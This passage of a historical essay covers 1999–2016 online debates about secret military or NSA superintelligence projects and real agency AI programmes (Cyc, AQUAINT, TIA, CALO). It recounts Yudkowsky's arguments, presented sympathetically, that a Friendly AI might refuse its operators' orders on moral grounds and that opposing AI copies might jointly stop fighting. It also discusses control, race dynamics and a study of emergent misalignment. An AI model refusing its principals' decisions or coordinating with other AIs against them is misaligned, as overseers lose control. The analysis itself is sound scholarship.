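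This is why the iceberg argument is so hard to refute, since its supporters can count grants as evidence for it without counting silence as evidence against it. Davis had argued the same way the year before, when Yudkowsky remarked that no agency had ever come to talk to him, so they either didn't know about his ideas or didn't care. Davis answered that they knew and cared but did not need him yet. He did not treat the lack of a visit from the NSA as evidence against this theory, though a visit would have confirmed it. Almost two years later, Spike Jones (2001) was also guessing when he wrote in *Re: sim general* that the military's war college simulated nearly everything but probably not a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from ordinary to overwhelming ability very quickly.

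Even if the secret projects existed, the agencies might not have done the work themselves. The Golem Project was university research in which a program designed robot bodies by generating many variants and keeping the best. In the spring of 2000 another extropian, arguing about the military of 2025, listed recent reports from the trade magazine Aviation Week. Boeing was about to unveil an unmanned combat aircraft, and an Army laboratory was putting together a "Jedi vest" from a palmtop computer, a satellite phone, a satellite navigation receiver and laser binoculars. Companies made most of this equipment. If the secret projects resembled the public ones, the agencies were paying outsiders for those too.

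Officials were also open about expecting rapid change. *Intelligence community on singularity* (Wiik, 2001), a post to the list, quoted a US national security commission that expected faster scientific discovery to be the main force changing national security over the next 25 years. Despite the post's title, AI was not among the commission's examples, which were the human genome, a working quantum computing device, the joining of organic and inorganic matter, and the mechanisms of ageing.

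Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people interested in cryptography, had a similar dispute in June 1994. Wilson (1994) warned subscribers not to judge the NSA by what they could see, since an intelligence agency's failures become public while its successes stay unknown. He believed the agency had bought more than four Connection Machines, among the most powerful computers of the time. Another subscriber replied that a large budget could buy "lots of slick hardware" without anyone knowing how to use it well, and that the NSA could also classify its incompetence as top secret. GCHQ's hidden discovery supports Wilson, but Molloy needed to answer the other subscriber's point, since outsiders can't tell a classified failure from a classified success.

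Molloy could have made the claim testable by saying what traces a secret project would leave, but named none. Good AI researchers might stop publishing, as the fission physicists had by 1942, or leave universities for jobs they could not describe. A project that needed a lot of computing would also have to buy it from somebody.

### If it only took billions

Franklin Wayne Poley responded to Molloy's remark about the military's millions by raising the possibility that the technology was already good enough to build machines that knew more than humans and learnt faster. It might "only" take some number of billions, which militaries had. He suggested the machines could then work on military science around the clock.

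Poley did not claim this was so. The US defence budget was then around $300 billion a year, so the military could certainly have found a few billion. But it is doubtful that money was the only thing missing, since it had not been for Strategic Computing. Samantha Atkins (2000) made the same objection to Poley within hours. She wrote that computers as complex as a human brain were at least "a jump in substrate" away, meaning they would need a new kind of hardware. She saw the software as a separate problem that would not solve itself, and thought two decades was a more likely minimum than one.

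If Atkins was right, the NSA could not have had near-human AI in 2000 at any price. An agency cannot avoid a limit in physics or manufacturing by working in secret, although it might order special hardware before anyone else can. She acknowledged that her date was much less certain than her reasoning. In March the people she followed had expected basic molecular manufacturing to be more than twenty years away, but by September their average had fallen to about twelve, so she thought she should probably shorten her guess for AI as well. Estimates that can fall by eight years in six months are not good evidence for or against a secret project. She was also wrong about the substrate, since today's models run on silicon chips, although in enormous numbers.

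Other extropians doubted that the government would have the most computing power. Paul Hughes (1999) argued that anyone who could harness the spare capacity of the internet would always have more than a central authority, but conceded that the government could do the same. Robert Bradbury (1999) didn't think it could, because people were unlikely to volunteer their machines and electricity for a government AI. His model was SETI@home, which had just begun using volunteers' home computers to search radio recordings for signals from aliens. He suspected that SETI@home was already using nearly as much processing power as the NSA, and imagined an "AI@home" that would bypass the military.

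Bradbury had no figure for the NSA, and adding up the power of home computers is misleading in any case. SETI@home could split its recordings into pieces for each computer to process alone, but training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, which home computers could not do over the telephone lines of 1999. Still, Bradbury and Hughes found a weakness in Davis's argument. Davis assumed that the government would have the best machines, but it had no monopoly on making or buying them.

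### What secrecy costs

On 13 August 1999 John Clark gave two reasons why the military would not be the first to build superintelligent AI. One was that putting a project into "deep black secrecy" raises its costs and cuts its rate of progress by about 30 per cent. He wrote that experience had shown this, but gave no source.

As an illustration, a secret project that moves at 0.7 times the speed of an open one would need 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as long. A task that takes a civilian team ten years would take the secret project about 14.3. To finish at the same time, the secret project would have to start about 4.3 years earlier or work about 1.43 times as fast as the civilian team before the penalty for secrecy.

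| Time for an open project | Time for a secret project | Head start needed to tie |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 years | 14.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 20 years | 28.6 years | 8.6 years |

On Clark's assumption, the head start an agency needs grows with the length of the project, so secrecy does the least harm to short ones. GCHQ's mathematicians needed only an idea and a few years. An agency starting twenty years of AI research would need a lead of most of a decade.

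This is a problem for Davis's programme, which would start only after a rival had. If the rival is already two years into a ten-year task, the agency has eight years left, and before the 30 per cent penalty it would have to be 1.79 times as fast as the rival to finish at the same time. Davis also expected the work to be cautious and gradual, which would slow it further. Clark doubted that anyone would be so patient. He asked whether a researcher who had given a whole career to the project, and did not know how far ahead the others were, would deliberately slow down.

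The effect on cost depends on how one reads Clark's sentence. If he meant that a secret project costs 30 per cent more each year and also takes 1.43 times as long, its total cost is 1.86 times that of an open one. A military could probably tolerate the extra cost more easily than the delay.

Secrecy would slow research because an agency can hire only people who pass its checks, and it stops them from discussing their research problems with most of those who might help. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, an essay on how leaks might affect dangerous AI projects, reports that after Edward Snowden took documents from the NSA in 2013, the intelligence agencies began to require two people to be present whenever anyone opened a sensitive file. They probably also became stricter about whom they approved, which would mean turning away some suitable candidates. The essay also reports that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel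 favoured complete openness for his own project because he thought it would speed up the work.

However, a secret team can still read everything that open teams publish. Suppose half of the ten-year task consisted of results that the agency could take from journals as they appeared. The penalty would then apply only to the other half, and the whole task would take 12.1 years instead of 14.3. Clark's estimate also seems hard to reconcile with the Manhattan Project, which went from Army control to a tested bomb in about three years under heavy secrecy, though nobody can say how long an open project would have taken.

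Spudboy100 thought secret projects had a poor record, and cited the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret aircraft design shop. After several decades, Spudboy100 wrote, it had produced a few drones, the experimental aircraft Tacit Blue, the B-2 bomber and the stealth fighter, which was "not much to demonstrate". This underrates the aircraft and credits Lockheed with two that its competitor Northrop made, Tacit Blue and the B-2. Lockheed's stealth fighter, the F-117, first flew in 1981, and the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1988. So secret projects could produce new machines that worked and keep them hidden for years, but in these cases the government did it by hiring companies.

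### Where the best people would go

Clark's other reason was that he expected the brightest researchers, and "especially the very brightest", to choose corporate research. He thought AI would be worth as much to civilians as to the military, so whoever built it in the private sector could become fantastically rich.

Nearly two years later, Jones described the difference in living standards. The colonels most likely to become generals or admirals were those who cut costs best. An admiral in charge of a programme worth several hundred million dollars drank coffee from a styrofoam cup and put money for it in a jar, while many 25-year-old chief executives in Silicon Valley had nicer offices and far higher salaries.

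Clark's argument holds only if the very brightest people care mainly about money, and the same thread contained a counterexample. Ten days earlier, Yudkowsky had said he would "jump at the chance" to work on a government AI, provided nobody made him load it with coercive controls. His condition was technical, and he did not mention pay. Cocks had also joined GCHQ with no prospect of a fortune, though he had fewer employers to choose from than an AI researcher did in 1999.

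Companies pay high salaries once they can see a product, and in 1999 hardly any were offering them for work on general intelligence. An agency willing to wait for results could in principle have hired good people cheaply. Hiring them would have become much harder once investors noticed the field, which is roughly when Davis expected the government to start.

Losing most brilliant people to industry hardly matters to an agency if the task needs only three of them, as at GCHQ. But an agency that cannot match private rewards has a serious problem if the task needs hundreds of specialists who have already built similar systems. The people on these lists mostly pictured a small group with a seed AI, so Clark's point was weaker on their assumptions than it would be for a large engineering project.

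Spudboy100 put the case about talent more bluntly, arguing that if Hugo de Garis was not working on military AI, then the best researchers were not, and that this would slow the work badly. De Garis ran a research group that made what he called "artificial brains", and Molloy's word for future machine minds, "artilects", came from him. Spudboy100's inference assumes that one researcher can stand for the best in a whole field, and the main authority for de Garis's importance was de Garis himself, who introduces himself in *The Artilect War* as the person who largely pioneered the field. He also writes there that he fears what such work may do to humanity in the second half of the twenty-first century, which suggests he did not think anyone was about to finish it.

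### Wales, Rogers and the machine gun

The March 2001 discussion on SL4 began with weapons. Jimmy Wales, who had co-founded Wikipedia two months before, thought smarter machines would obviously matter to the military. James Rogers had objected that such machines would cost far more than the soldiers they replaced. Wales agreed this was true in 2001, but asked what would happen after another 20 or 30 years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. He imagined computers with 1,000, 100,000 or a million times as much power per dollar. Those figures are about right for steady growth. Doubling every two years multiplies power per dollar by about 1,000 after 20 years and 33,000 after 30, and doubling every 18 months multiplies it by about a million after 30.

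For example, Wales proposed a .50 calibre machine gun with an automatic mode like the one on his camera. The soldier would hold down the trigger, and the gun would time each shot to hit enemies and miss friends.

Rogers (2001), in *Re: Military applications of SI*, answered that Wales had misunderstood what holds weapons back. The most advanced American systems then in testing, which had to tell many targets apart in real time, typically ran on MIPS R2000 or R3000 or Motorola 68K processors, designs that dated from the 1980s or earlier. These were fast enough, because a computer could already issue commands faster than any mechanism could carry them out. Engineers made progress instead through stronger, harder and more heat-resistant materials. In effect, he argued that armed forces gain from AI only where computing is the bottleneck, and that they have little to gain from it because the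 bottleneck in weapons is materials. If that were true, the armed forces would also have had little reason to develop much skill in AI.

He had four objections to the gun:

- Soldiers often have good reasons to shoot at things other than people.
- Even a human sometimes can't tell friend from enemy at arm's length. The enemy may be wearing the wrong uniform, or may hide his weapon when he sees the gun.
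- The gun would have to re-aim within a few hundredths of a second, while muzzle blast blinded its sensors and recoil shook its optics.
- No single soldier could carry a .50 calibre machine gun anyway.

The last two are about mechanics and support his general claim, but the second undercuts it. Rogers said that people identify targets from a huge amount of context, visual and otherwise, that would be virtually impossible for a machine to use. A stronger barrel would not help with that, because the limit is on intelligence. Old chips were fast enough for the weapons of 2001 partly because designers had left the hardest judgements to the soldier. When DARPA had tried to give such judgements to a machine, in its self-driving vehicle, it had estimated that proper vision would take hundreds of times more computing power than it had.

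Rogers's better reply, in the same message, was that by the time computers were a million times cheaper, so much else would have changed that current military doctrine would be obsolete, and nobody could say what a machine gun would be for. This casts doubt on Wales's example but not on his main point, that better thinking would be useful to an army in some form. Rogers accepted that machines would continue to evaluate sensor data, control fire and advise commanders, with humans still pulling the trigger.

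His argument also does not cover the agencies at the top of Davis's list. Codebreakers had been short of computing power since before electronic computers existed. Burke's *It Wasn't All Magic*, a history that the NSA published, follows American and British attempts to automate codebreaking from the 1930s to the fast, flexible machines of the late 1950s and early 1960s. An agency short of computing power has good reason to hire people who are good with computers and to buy the best machines on sale, as the NSA did. But a machine can get much better at searching through keys without understanding anything, so the NSA could have kept improving its codebreaking for decades without coming any closer to a general intelligence.

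## The argument over whether a military would want it, 1999 to 2003

Jeff Davis, who in August 1999 predicted a secret American AI programme, thought the government would want a machine with a mind of its own as long as it obeyed. He expected the programme to make control a top priority and to hold back the AI's stronger abilities until its keepers had verified that control. Its masters, he wrote, would want a "slavish, craven, and obsequious little beastie". Davis disliked the prospect. He wrote, in a passage that Bradbury quoted the next day, that even government at its best would be a poor master for a superior intelligence, and that spies and soldiers were hardly government at its best.

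Yudkowsky replied to Davis within hours. He said he would happily help the United States with a programme to make people smarter, and would help China, Iraq or Serbia if they asked first. He would work on a government AI only if it carried no "coercions", by which he seems to have meant controls that override the AI's own reasoning. He did not see how programmers could completely control a superintelligence when they could not even get software to understand what year it was. He also argued that a free AI would always be "a thousand miles ahead" of a supposedly controllable one. He would not help a military that couldn't understand this, even if it lost battles as a result. He did not object to the AI being watched constantly, as long as nobody asked him to distort its code.

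The point about complete control is true but proves little, because armies already rely on soldiers and equipment that they control incompletely. The claim about the free AI matters more, since it would give a military a selfish reason to stop requiring obedience. Whether it is true depends on where the AI's improvement comes from. Davis himself thought that an AI allowed to reprogram itself could not be controlled. Forbidding self-reprogramming would stop most progress if that is the main source of improvement, but would do little harm if improvement comes mostly from human engineers and more chips. So far the evidence is against Yudkowsky, because companies train today's language models to follow instructions, and that training is much of what makes them useful. But this is weak evidence about a superintelligence.

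### What DARPA was buying from Cycorp

Stephen Reed introduced himself to SL4 in May 2002. He worked at Cycorp, a company in Austin, Texas, whose Cyc system was a huge store of common-sense facts written in formal logic, so that a program could reason from them. *Story of Cyc*, a mailing-list post, quotes a magazine article about a demonstration for the US Department of Defense in spring 2000. A programmer typed in a question about anthrax, and the program asked whether the word meant the heavy-metal band, the bacterium or the disease.

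On 20 May, Reed (2002) listed what Cyc had and what it lacked. It had more than 100,000 terms in a single hierarchy, more than 10,000 kinds of relationship between them, and over a million facts. It could draw conclusions from these facts, but Cycorp had chosen a logic so expressive that the program could not guarantee an answer. With a dictionary of 10,000 English terms, it could parse some simple sentences. It did not yet have:

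- reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards
- behaviour directed at goals, or tasks that it started itself
- a robust understanding of ordinary language
- code that could modify itself.

Reed acknowledged that Cyc's average of ten facts per term was very far short of what an AI needs to know about a concept.

DARPA was paying for three pieces of this work. One project built tools for adding knowledge to Cyc, and another extended its ability to work with structured data. The third supplied a common vocabulary for counter-terrorism software that searched text for links between people and things. Cycorp's first product, which looked for ways an adversary might break into a computer network, was already in use at a strategic military facility.

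*KRAKEN* (Matthews, 2004), Cycorp's final report on the first of these projects, covers June 2000 to February 2004 and names Reed as one of the project's earlier managers. The project aimed to let experts who were not logicians enter what they knew. Testers tried the system on molecular biology in the first year, on rules for criticising military plans in the second, and on judging terrain for attack and defence in the third. One subcontractor was Teknowledge, which had failed to deliver a general-purpose expert system under Strategic Computing.

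This research was contracted out, and nobody treated it as the start of a decisive weapon. The Air Force cleared the final report for release to the public, "including foreign nations", and Cycorp was publishing a free version of its system, OpenCyc, for anyone to download and extend. Reed did describe a route from Cyc to a seed AI. Cycorp would extend Cyc's vocabulary to describe its own behaviour, let the stored knowledge govern that behaviour, and then elaborate the behaviour until it amounted to a seed AI. Nearly all of the difficulty is in the last step. In June 2002 Finney called the project "massively failing" and saw little evidence that AI was on a successful path. Davis reasonably asked whether this was the press's opinion or Finney's own. Reed's list of missing parts is better evidence of how far Cyc had to go than Finney's remark.

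Reed (2002) also wrote, in *Albus / NIST / RMA*, that if the rest of the world did nothing, general AI might well come out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian government laboratory. Davis and Molloy had never been so specific about who in government might do the work. In the design James Albus developed at NIST, sensors feed a model of the world, a second component judges how good the situation is, and a third decides what the machine should do next. Many such loops are stacked, with perceptions passing up and commands passing down. Reed wanted Cycorp to rebuild the design around Cyc. However, NIST was using Albus's design for factory automation and self-driving vehicles, and the software it offered for download left out the planner and the other sophisticated reasoning.

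### "Military Friendly AI"

Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for AI whose goals stay good for humans as it becomes more capable. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) had set out a design for it on behalf of the Singularity Institute, the small non-profit where he worked. Reed said that a researcher could build such an AI for the military. Yudkowsky would have liked to answer that this was too dangerous to consider, but in *Military Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message of 27 June, he conceded that Reed was right.

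The concession follows from how Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI would learn morality. He had explained on the extropians list earlier that month that it would study its programmers' answers to moral questions, work out the reasoning behind them, and adopt that reasoning rather than copy their conclusions. The programmers therefore did not have to be right, but Yudkowsky insisted that they do their honest best, so that the AI could see how a person reaches an answer. He wanted a method that would lead any team's AI to a good outcome "regardless of what their programmers started out believing", as he wrote on 23 June, so he could hardly exclude programmers for believing in military service.

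He then applied this to combat:

1. If people of conscience can become soldiers, obey orders and write weapons software, a young Friendly AI should be able to do the same.
2. If the researcher honestly believes the work is right, the AI comes to no moral harm, even if the researcher is mistaken. An AI that had fought in an unjust war should, on growing up, say "Oops" and get over it.
3. Killing for what seem like good reasons might corrupt a human, but he could see no reason why it would corrupt an AI.
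4. The researcher could even tell the AI that a war was unjust, but that it should fight anyway to keep the funding flowing, because it would later save more lives than it had taken. Only a very alien mind could go along with this unharmed, and he thought an AI would be that alien.

Nobody had built an AI that learnt in this way, so these were deductions from a design. The third step now looks doubtful, because narrow bad conduct can spread through an AI. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The effect disappeared when the training examples showed users asking for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on honesty rather well, though a language model learning from examples is very different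 from the AI he had in mind.

Yudkowsky thought the real danger was that the military would not let the AI mature. He imagined the Singularity Institute selling small AIs to target advertisements, and a customer complaining that one of them refused to target cigarette ads. The institute would refund the money and hold an enormous celebration, because the AI had begun to correct its programmers' morals. If a military AI refused to fight in certain wars, its researchers would probably treat the refusal as a fault. At first they might overrule the AI and miss the chance to encourage its judgement. They would probably also make up justifications for the war, which would damage the parts of the AI meant to repair its mistakes. If it still refused, they might alter it directly to make it comply, and this, he wrote, would definitely break its development.

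He illustrated the difference between a mind and a tool with two armies that use copies of the same AI against each other. An ordinary weapon would work for both sides, but he strongly suspected that if the two copies of the AI could talk, at least one would stop fighting. He based this on the economist Robin Hanson's work on why fully rational agents who know each other's opinions can't agree to disagree. He thought a Friendly AI could be a soldier of conscience who would die before fighting for the wrong side, but could not be a weapon. He didn't know whether anyone could put that in a DARPA grant or explain it to a general. If someone who knew the military said that nobody could, he would take it as a strong reason not to build a seed AI with weapons money.

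His guess about what commanders want has held up well, since the Pentagon has asked its AI suppliers for models that seldom refuse requests. He also said the same thing could happen in a company, or anywhere developers answered to someone who cared more about something else. His example supports this. A non-profit might celebrate losing a cigarette advertiser, but an advertising firm that depended on tobacco money would be as tempted as a general to fix the AI.

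In 1999 Yudkowsky argued against coercing an AI into obedience because it would make the AI slow, which a general might discover after a defeat. By 2002 his objection was that such an AI would be unable to correct its own moral errors, which a general might not discover until the AI was too powerful to repair. The later argument is more alarming but less likely to change a military's behaviour.

### The race to be first

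Rivalry gave agencies a reason to build AI even if they disliked the risks. Smigrodzki (2002), in *RE: Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, argued that only political unification could stop them from doing so. He thought governments could track every competent AI researcher and every large hardware purchase, but would not be scared enough to do so in time. Competition between states would then ensure that "well-funded military labs" built superhuman warriors long before terrorists could. Yudkowsky made the related argument that trying to slow AI down would stop non-profit and university research before commercial research, and commercial research before military research. Neither named a military laboratory that was trying to build such AI, and Smigrodzki's comparison with terrorists left out companies, which were the stronger competitors.

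Anders Sandberg, then at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, worked out when a race would happen. Sandberg (2003), in *Re: Is this safe/prudent ?*, a message to the extropians of 12 August, asked whether an AI could rapidly improve itself, whether the first such AI would be hard to make, and whether its effect would be small or large. Three yes-or-no questions give eight scenarios. The first two determine who could succeed:

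| Rapid self-improvement? | High threshold to get started? | Who could get there |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Many researchers, by gradual progress |
| No | Yes | Only a huge push, and perhaps nobody |
| Yes | No | Small groups as well as states, though a large project has an advantage |
| Yes | Yes | A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project |

Sandberg wrote that if rapid self-improvement is possible, AI is a "first come, first win" situation that promotes arms races. He corrected the third question, replacing AI's real effect with its perceived effect, because governments respond to how powerful they believe AI will be.

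Sandberg argued that if policymakers came to believe a powerful AI was possible but hard to start, they would have reason to set up a central project and discourage others. He compared this with the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's proposal that a single international project develop nanotechnology first and set the rules for it, though he disagreed with much of that proposal. If policymakers thought a powerful AI was easy to start, they would treat amateur AI research like homemade bioweapons. "Expect marines kicking in doors," he wrote. In 2003 policymakers either had not heard of the idea or thought it unlikely, so he expected neither big projects nor raids.

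On this analysis, a security agency in 2003 had almost no incentive to race, however large the prize. Sandberg's advice was that people who thought a seed AI was easy should generally work in secret, since publicity would bring in the military, while those who thought it was hard should speak up if they hoped to join the big project. An agency that listened to outsiders would therefore hear mostly from people who wanted it to spend a lot of money.

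Sandberg said that scenarios without rapid self-improvement were real possibilities, but set them aside for the sake of argument. Much of what followed matched those scenarios, as AI improved over many years through the work of a large research community and then through enormous spending.

### Hibbard's case for regulation

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the organisations that owned the largest AIs would decide what those AIs valued, so it would not matter much whether the researchers were honest. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas, but he thought the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He therefore wanted a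 public movement to push for regulation, enforced by an agency that would monitor AI development. Yudkowsky had predicted in his 2001 design document that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He expected the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendly AI right.

Hibbard was right about the scale of the computers, and his point about owners is consistent with Yudkowsky's own fear of commanders who want a docile tool. His remedy is weakest when the owner is a military, because the government would have to enforce the rules against itself. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

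He also warned that governments might seize breakthrough research and forbid its publication, as he said they had done with cryptography in the 1970s. He exaggerated the precedent. The designers of DES kept their design criteria secret, but the government did not stop Diffie and Hellman from publishing.

### Whether a wish for obedience stops an agency from building

If commanders believe that an obedient AI would be nearly as capable as a free one, they can satisfy both incentives by building an obedient one. Their wish for control then affects only how they design the AI, not whether they build it. Davis expected roughly this, and generals would have been easy to persuade.

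If commanders instead accept Yudkowsky's view that control greatly reduces an AI's capability, their choice depends on their rivals. An agency with no known rival can settle for limited tools. It might never attempt a superintelligence and instead buy programs like Cyc, which had no goals and so could not refuse an order on principle. An agency with a rival close behind has to loosen its controls, let the rival overtake it or stop the rival. Sandberg's marines and Hibbard's seizures are both ways of stopping a rival, and neither requires the agency to build anything.

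A military that insists on obedient AI has a reason to develop it in-house, because a supplier can train its own refusals into a product. But the same insistence drives away researchers who object to it, as Yudkowsky did, so the agencies with the strongest motive to build may have the most trouble hiring. Losing these researchers adds to the shortage of talent that Clark had predicted for other reasons.

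Much of this depended on the idea of a seed AI. In May 2003 Ben Goertzel, in a message that Hibbard quoted, called the disagreement over the speed of progress the "most key point" in the dispute. Some people expected a radical insight to set off a hard takeoff, and others expected gradual progress. When Yudkowsky feared for the young AI, he assumed that a single system would grow from infancy to superintelligence and carry any early damage with it. If development is gradual, engineers replace one system with another and can notice some of the damage while the systems are still weak.

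Takeoff speed affects the race even more. In a hard takeoff, an agency that is a year late may have lost for good. If progress is gradual, the agency can let others pay for the early versions and buy a later one, though it will be behind for a while. Commanders would want obedience at either speed, and Hibbard's point about owners does not depend on a takeoff happening.

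## The agencies' AI programmes and what outsiders inferred, 2001 to 2016

Between 2001 and 2016 American security agencies paid for AI research far more ambitious than Cyc, the store of common-sense facts. They wanted a machine that could answer intelligence analysts' questions in plain English, and an office assistant that learnt on the job. Universities and companies did most of the work, and some of it ended up in well-known commercial products. But some people on internet forums, who saw mainly the NSA's budget and new buildings, concluded that the agency was probably ahead of everyone. They had little way to check until 2013, when Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists many of the agency's files.

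### "We are building HAL"

The Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA) had its offices in an NSA building and sponsored research for all the US intelligence agencies. One of its programmes was AQUAINT (Advanced Question Answering for Intelligence). In a January 2009 article, *The New Thought Police*, the journalist Bamford quotes a former AQUAINT researcher as saying "We are building HAL", after the talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She said the system could answer questions about what one person thought of another. She had left because she did not like looking into other people's secrets, and was working on similar search tools for doctors.

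NIST's *Advanced Question Answering for Intelligence* (2003) describes a more modest aim. Search engines returned links to documents, and analysts wanted answers, drawn from material in many languages and formats, some of it contradictory or deceptive. AQUAINT also sponsored an annual public contest at NIST. Voorhees and Dang (2005), in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*, explain how most entrants handled a factual question:

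1. The program works out what kind of answer it needs. "What is Hong Kong's population?" needs a number.
2. It searches an archive for passages containing the question's important words and related terms.
3. It compares the question with those passages and picks out possible answers of the right kind.
4. It ranks them and returns the best one. Some programs also searched the web, where a correct answer tends to turn up many times.

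A program like this can find a fact that somebody has already written down. It lacks goals and the ability to modify itself, two of the things Reed had listed as missing from Cyc.

The 2004 pilot project used harder questions. According to Bamford, thirteen military intelligence analysts searched three years of stories from the New York Times, the Associated Press and China's Xinhua agency, and wrote scenarios based on what they found. An NSA analyst turned the scenarios into 50 topics, each with a series of questions. The questions included whether Japan would use force to defend the Senkaku islands, and who belonged to a spy ring and how its members were related.

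NIST put the files from its *AQUAINT Relationship Pilot 2004* (2004) behind a password, but it ran the same task in the open contest a year later. Four military analysts wrote 25 topics, including one on how weapons reached Colombian insurgents. A good answer had to mention, for example, that aircraft carried arms from Jordan to Peru and dropped them over southern Colombia. The best system scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1, with human help, and the best fully automatic one, from MIT, scored 0.228. These scores slightly understate how good the systems were, because people disagree about which facts matter. On a similar task, a person at the University of Maryland who wrote the answers by hand scored only 0.299. Even so, the results gave outsiders no reason to compare the systems to HAL.

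Thirty groups took part in the 2005 contest, including the NSA, which entered its own system. This was one of the few times outsiders could compare the agency's AI with other groups' systems.

| Type of question | NSA's score | Best score | NSA's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 25.7% correct | 71.3% correct, Language Computer Corporation | 8th |
| Lists | 0.105 | 0.468, Language Computer Corporation | 6th |
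| Other interesting facts about a subject | 0.248 | 0.248, NSA | 1st |
| Overall | 0.222 | 0.534, Language Computer Corporation | 5th |

The NSA's team was competent, with an overall score statistically level with IBM's and higher than those of most of the universities. But it was far behind a small Texas company on a task the agency badly wanted to automate. A classified version of its system may have done better on the agency's own data, but a lead of decades would be hard to reconcile with this result.

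Even this system was only partly in-house. Of the six people credited with the 2006 version, one worked for the Defense Department at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters. Two came from small Maryland companies and three from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory.

ARDA worked mainly by paying outsiders. Its *Call for 2005 Challenge Workshop Proposals* offered $1 million to $1.5 million for 12- to 18-month projects and $100,000 to $500,000 for shorter explorations. It encouraged applications from people who did not usually work for the government. Every team had to find a "government champion" to help bring its results into use, so ARDA apparently did not expect the agencies to adopt them otherwise. One AQUAINT project, Brandeis University's *TARSQI*, studied how a program can work out when events happened and in what order. Brandeis shared the work with Georgetown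 University and a research institute, ISI.

The same call indicates what the intelligence agencies wanted from AI. They had more data than they could read, so ARDA asked for ways to sort incoming petabytes into what to store, what to show an analyst at once and what to delete. It was also paying for software that recorded an analyst's searches and drafts, so that an automated "devil's advocate" could point out a hypothesis the analyst had dropped too early. These tools would help analysts do their existing jobs and did not require general intelligence.

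The best-known system to grow out of AQUAINT is IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions at the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011. IBM had developed its earlier question-answering system partly with AQUAINT money. That system did badly at Jeopardy!, so the same research group rebuilt most of it to create Watson. IBM then sold Watson to hospitals and other businesses. The intelligence agencies had helped pay for the skills behind Watson, but they did not own it.

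### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002 DARPA opened an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser. Poindexter reasoned that terrorists planning an attack have to travel, rent rooms and buy materials, and that each step leaves a record. His project, Total Information Awareness (TIA), aimed to build a program that could search all such records together and might recognise the pattern before the attack. Contractors did the work here too. A consulting firm, Hicks & Associates, won a $19 million contract to build the prototype, and universities and other companies developed many of the components.

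The project became notorious in November 2002, when newspapers described it as a plan to watch the whole population. Congress restricted it early in 2003. That July, senators attacked another of Poindexter's projects, a market where traders could bet on political events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations. He resigned in August, and in September Congress ended TIA's funding and closed most of his office.

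However, a classified annex to the same law allowed some of the research to continue for use against foreign targets. In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that two of the most important parts had moved to ARDA. The prototype was now called "Basketball", and a set of tools to help analysts think through possible threats was now called "Topsail". Some of the same contractors were still working on them.

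This is the best support from these years for J. R. Molloy's idea that the visible projects were only a small part of what existed. An agency did move AI research out of sight, and journalists took more than two years to find it. DARPA had lost the open programme because voters disliked it, which was a political reason for secrecy that the mailing lists had hardly discussed. But Basketball and Topsail were tools for searching and organising information, built by private firms.

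Bamford suggests that AQUAINT may have been a revival of TIA. This seems unlikely, since by his own account AQUAINT's original goal dates from the 1990s. He has stronger evidence that some politicians were worried. After a secret briefing on NSA data mining in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that the briefing had reminded him of TIA.

### CALO, the soldier's servant

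DARPA openly wanted something close to human-level AI. In 2002 the head of its computing office argued that faster chips were making computers bigger and more fragile without making them any smarter. He therefore wanted DARPA to fund systems that could reason, learn from experience and explain themselves. He expected the objection that AI had never delivered what was promised, and answered that learning programs now worked on an industrial scale and that chips as complex as a primate's brain were in sight.

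DARPA called for proposals for "systems that know what they are doing", a phrase the AI researcher Sloman quotes on a web page about the initiative. The systems were supposed to cope with surprises and so avoid the brittleness of the expert systems that DARPA had funded in the 1980s. DARPA discussed the plan with researchers at a workshop in Virginia in November 2002. Sloman later complained that many of the agency's documents had disappeared from the web, and that it seemed not to care about preserving its history.

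The largest project to come out of this was CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, led the work from 2003 to 2008, with more than 300 researchers from about 25 universities and companies. Press accounts usually put the cost at about $150 million. Carnegie Mellon University ran a smaller sister project.

CALO was supposed to do an office assistant's job. It sorted email and files by project, scheduled and transcribed meetings, and put together briefing material. Evaluators let people use CALO for a while, then gave the same exam to it and to a copy that had not been allowed to learn. The difference between the two scores measured what CALO had learned by itself. This was a better test than Strategic Computing's public demonstrations, because engineers could not pass it by preparing for one particular day.

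As a contractor, SRI could generally keep the rights to what it invented, and in 2007 it set up a company called Siri to sell an assistant for mobile phones. Adam Cheyer, one of CALO's lead engineers, co-founded the company. Siri released its app in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later and built the assistant into the iPhone in October 2011. It is unclear how much of CALO's software went into Siri, and the people and ideas probably mattered more.

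The Army added some of CALO's DARPA-funded learning tools to Command Post of the Future, the software its officers used to follow operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. But Siri, the product that made the research famous, belonged to Apple, which sold it to the public as part of its phones. CALO also fell well short of what DARPA had asked for. It combined many separate learning programs, each handling one kind of office task, and did not lead to a general reasoner.

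### What the forums made of the NSA

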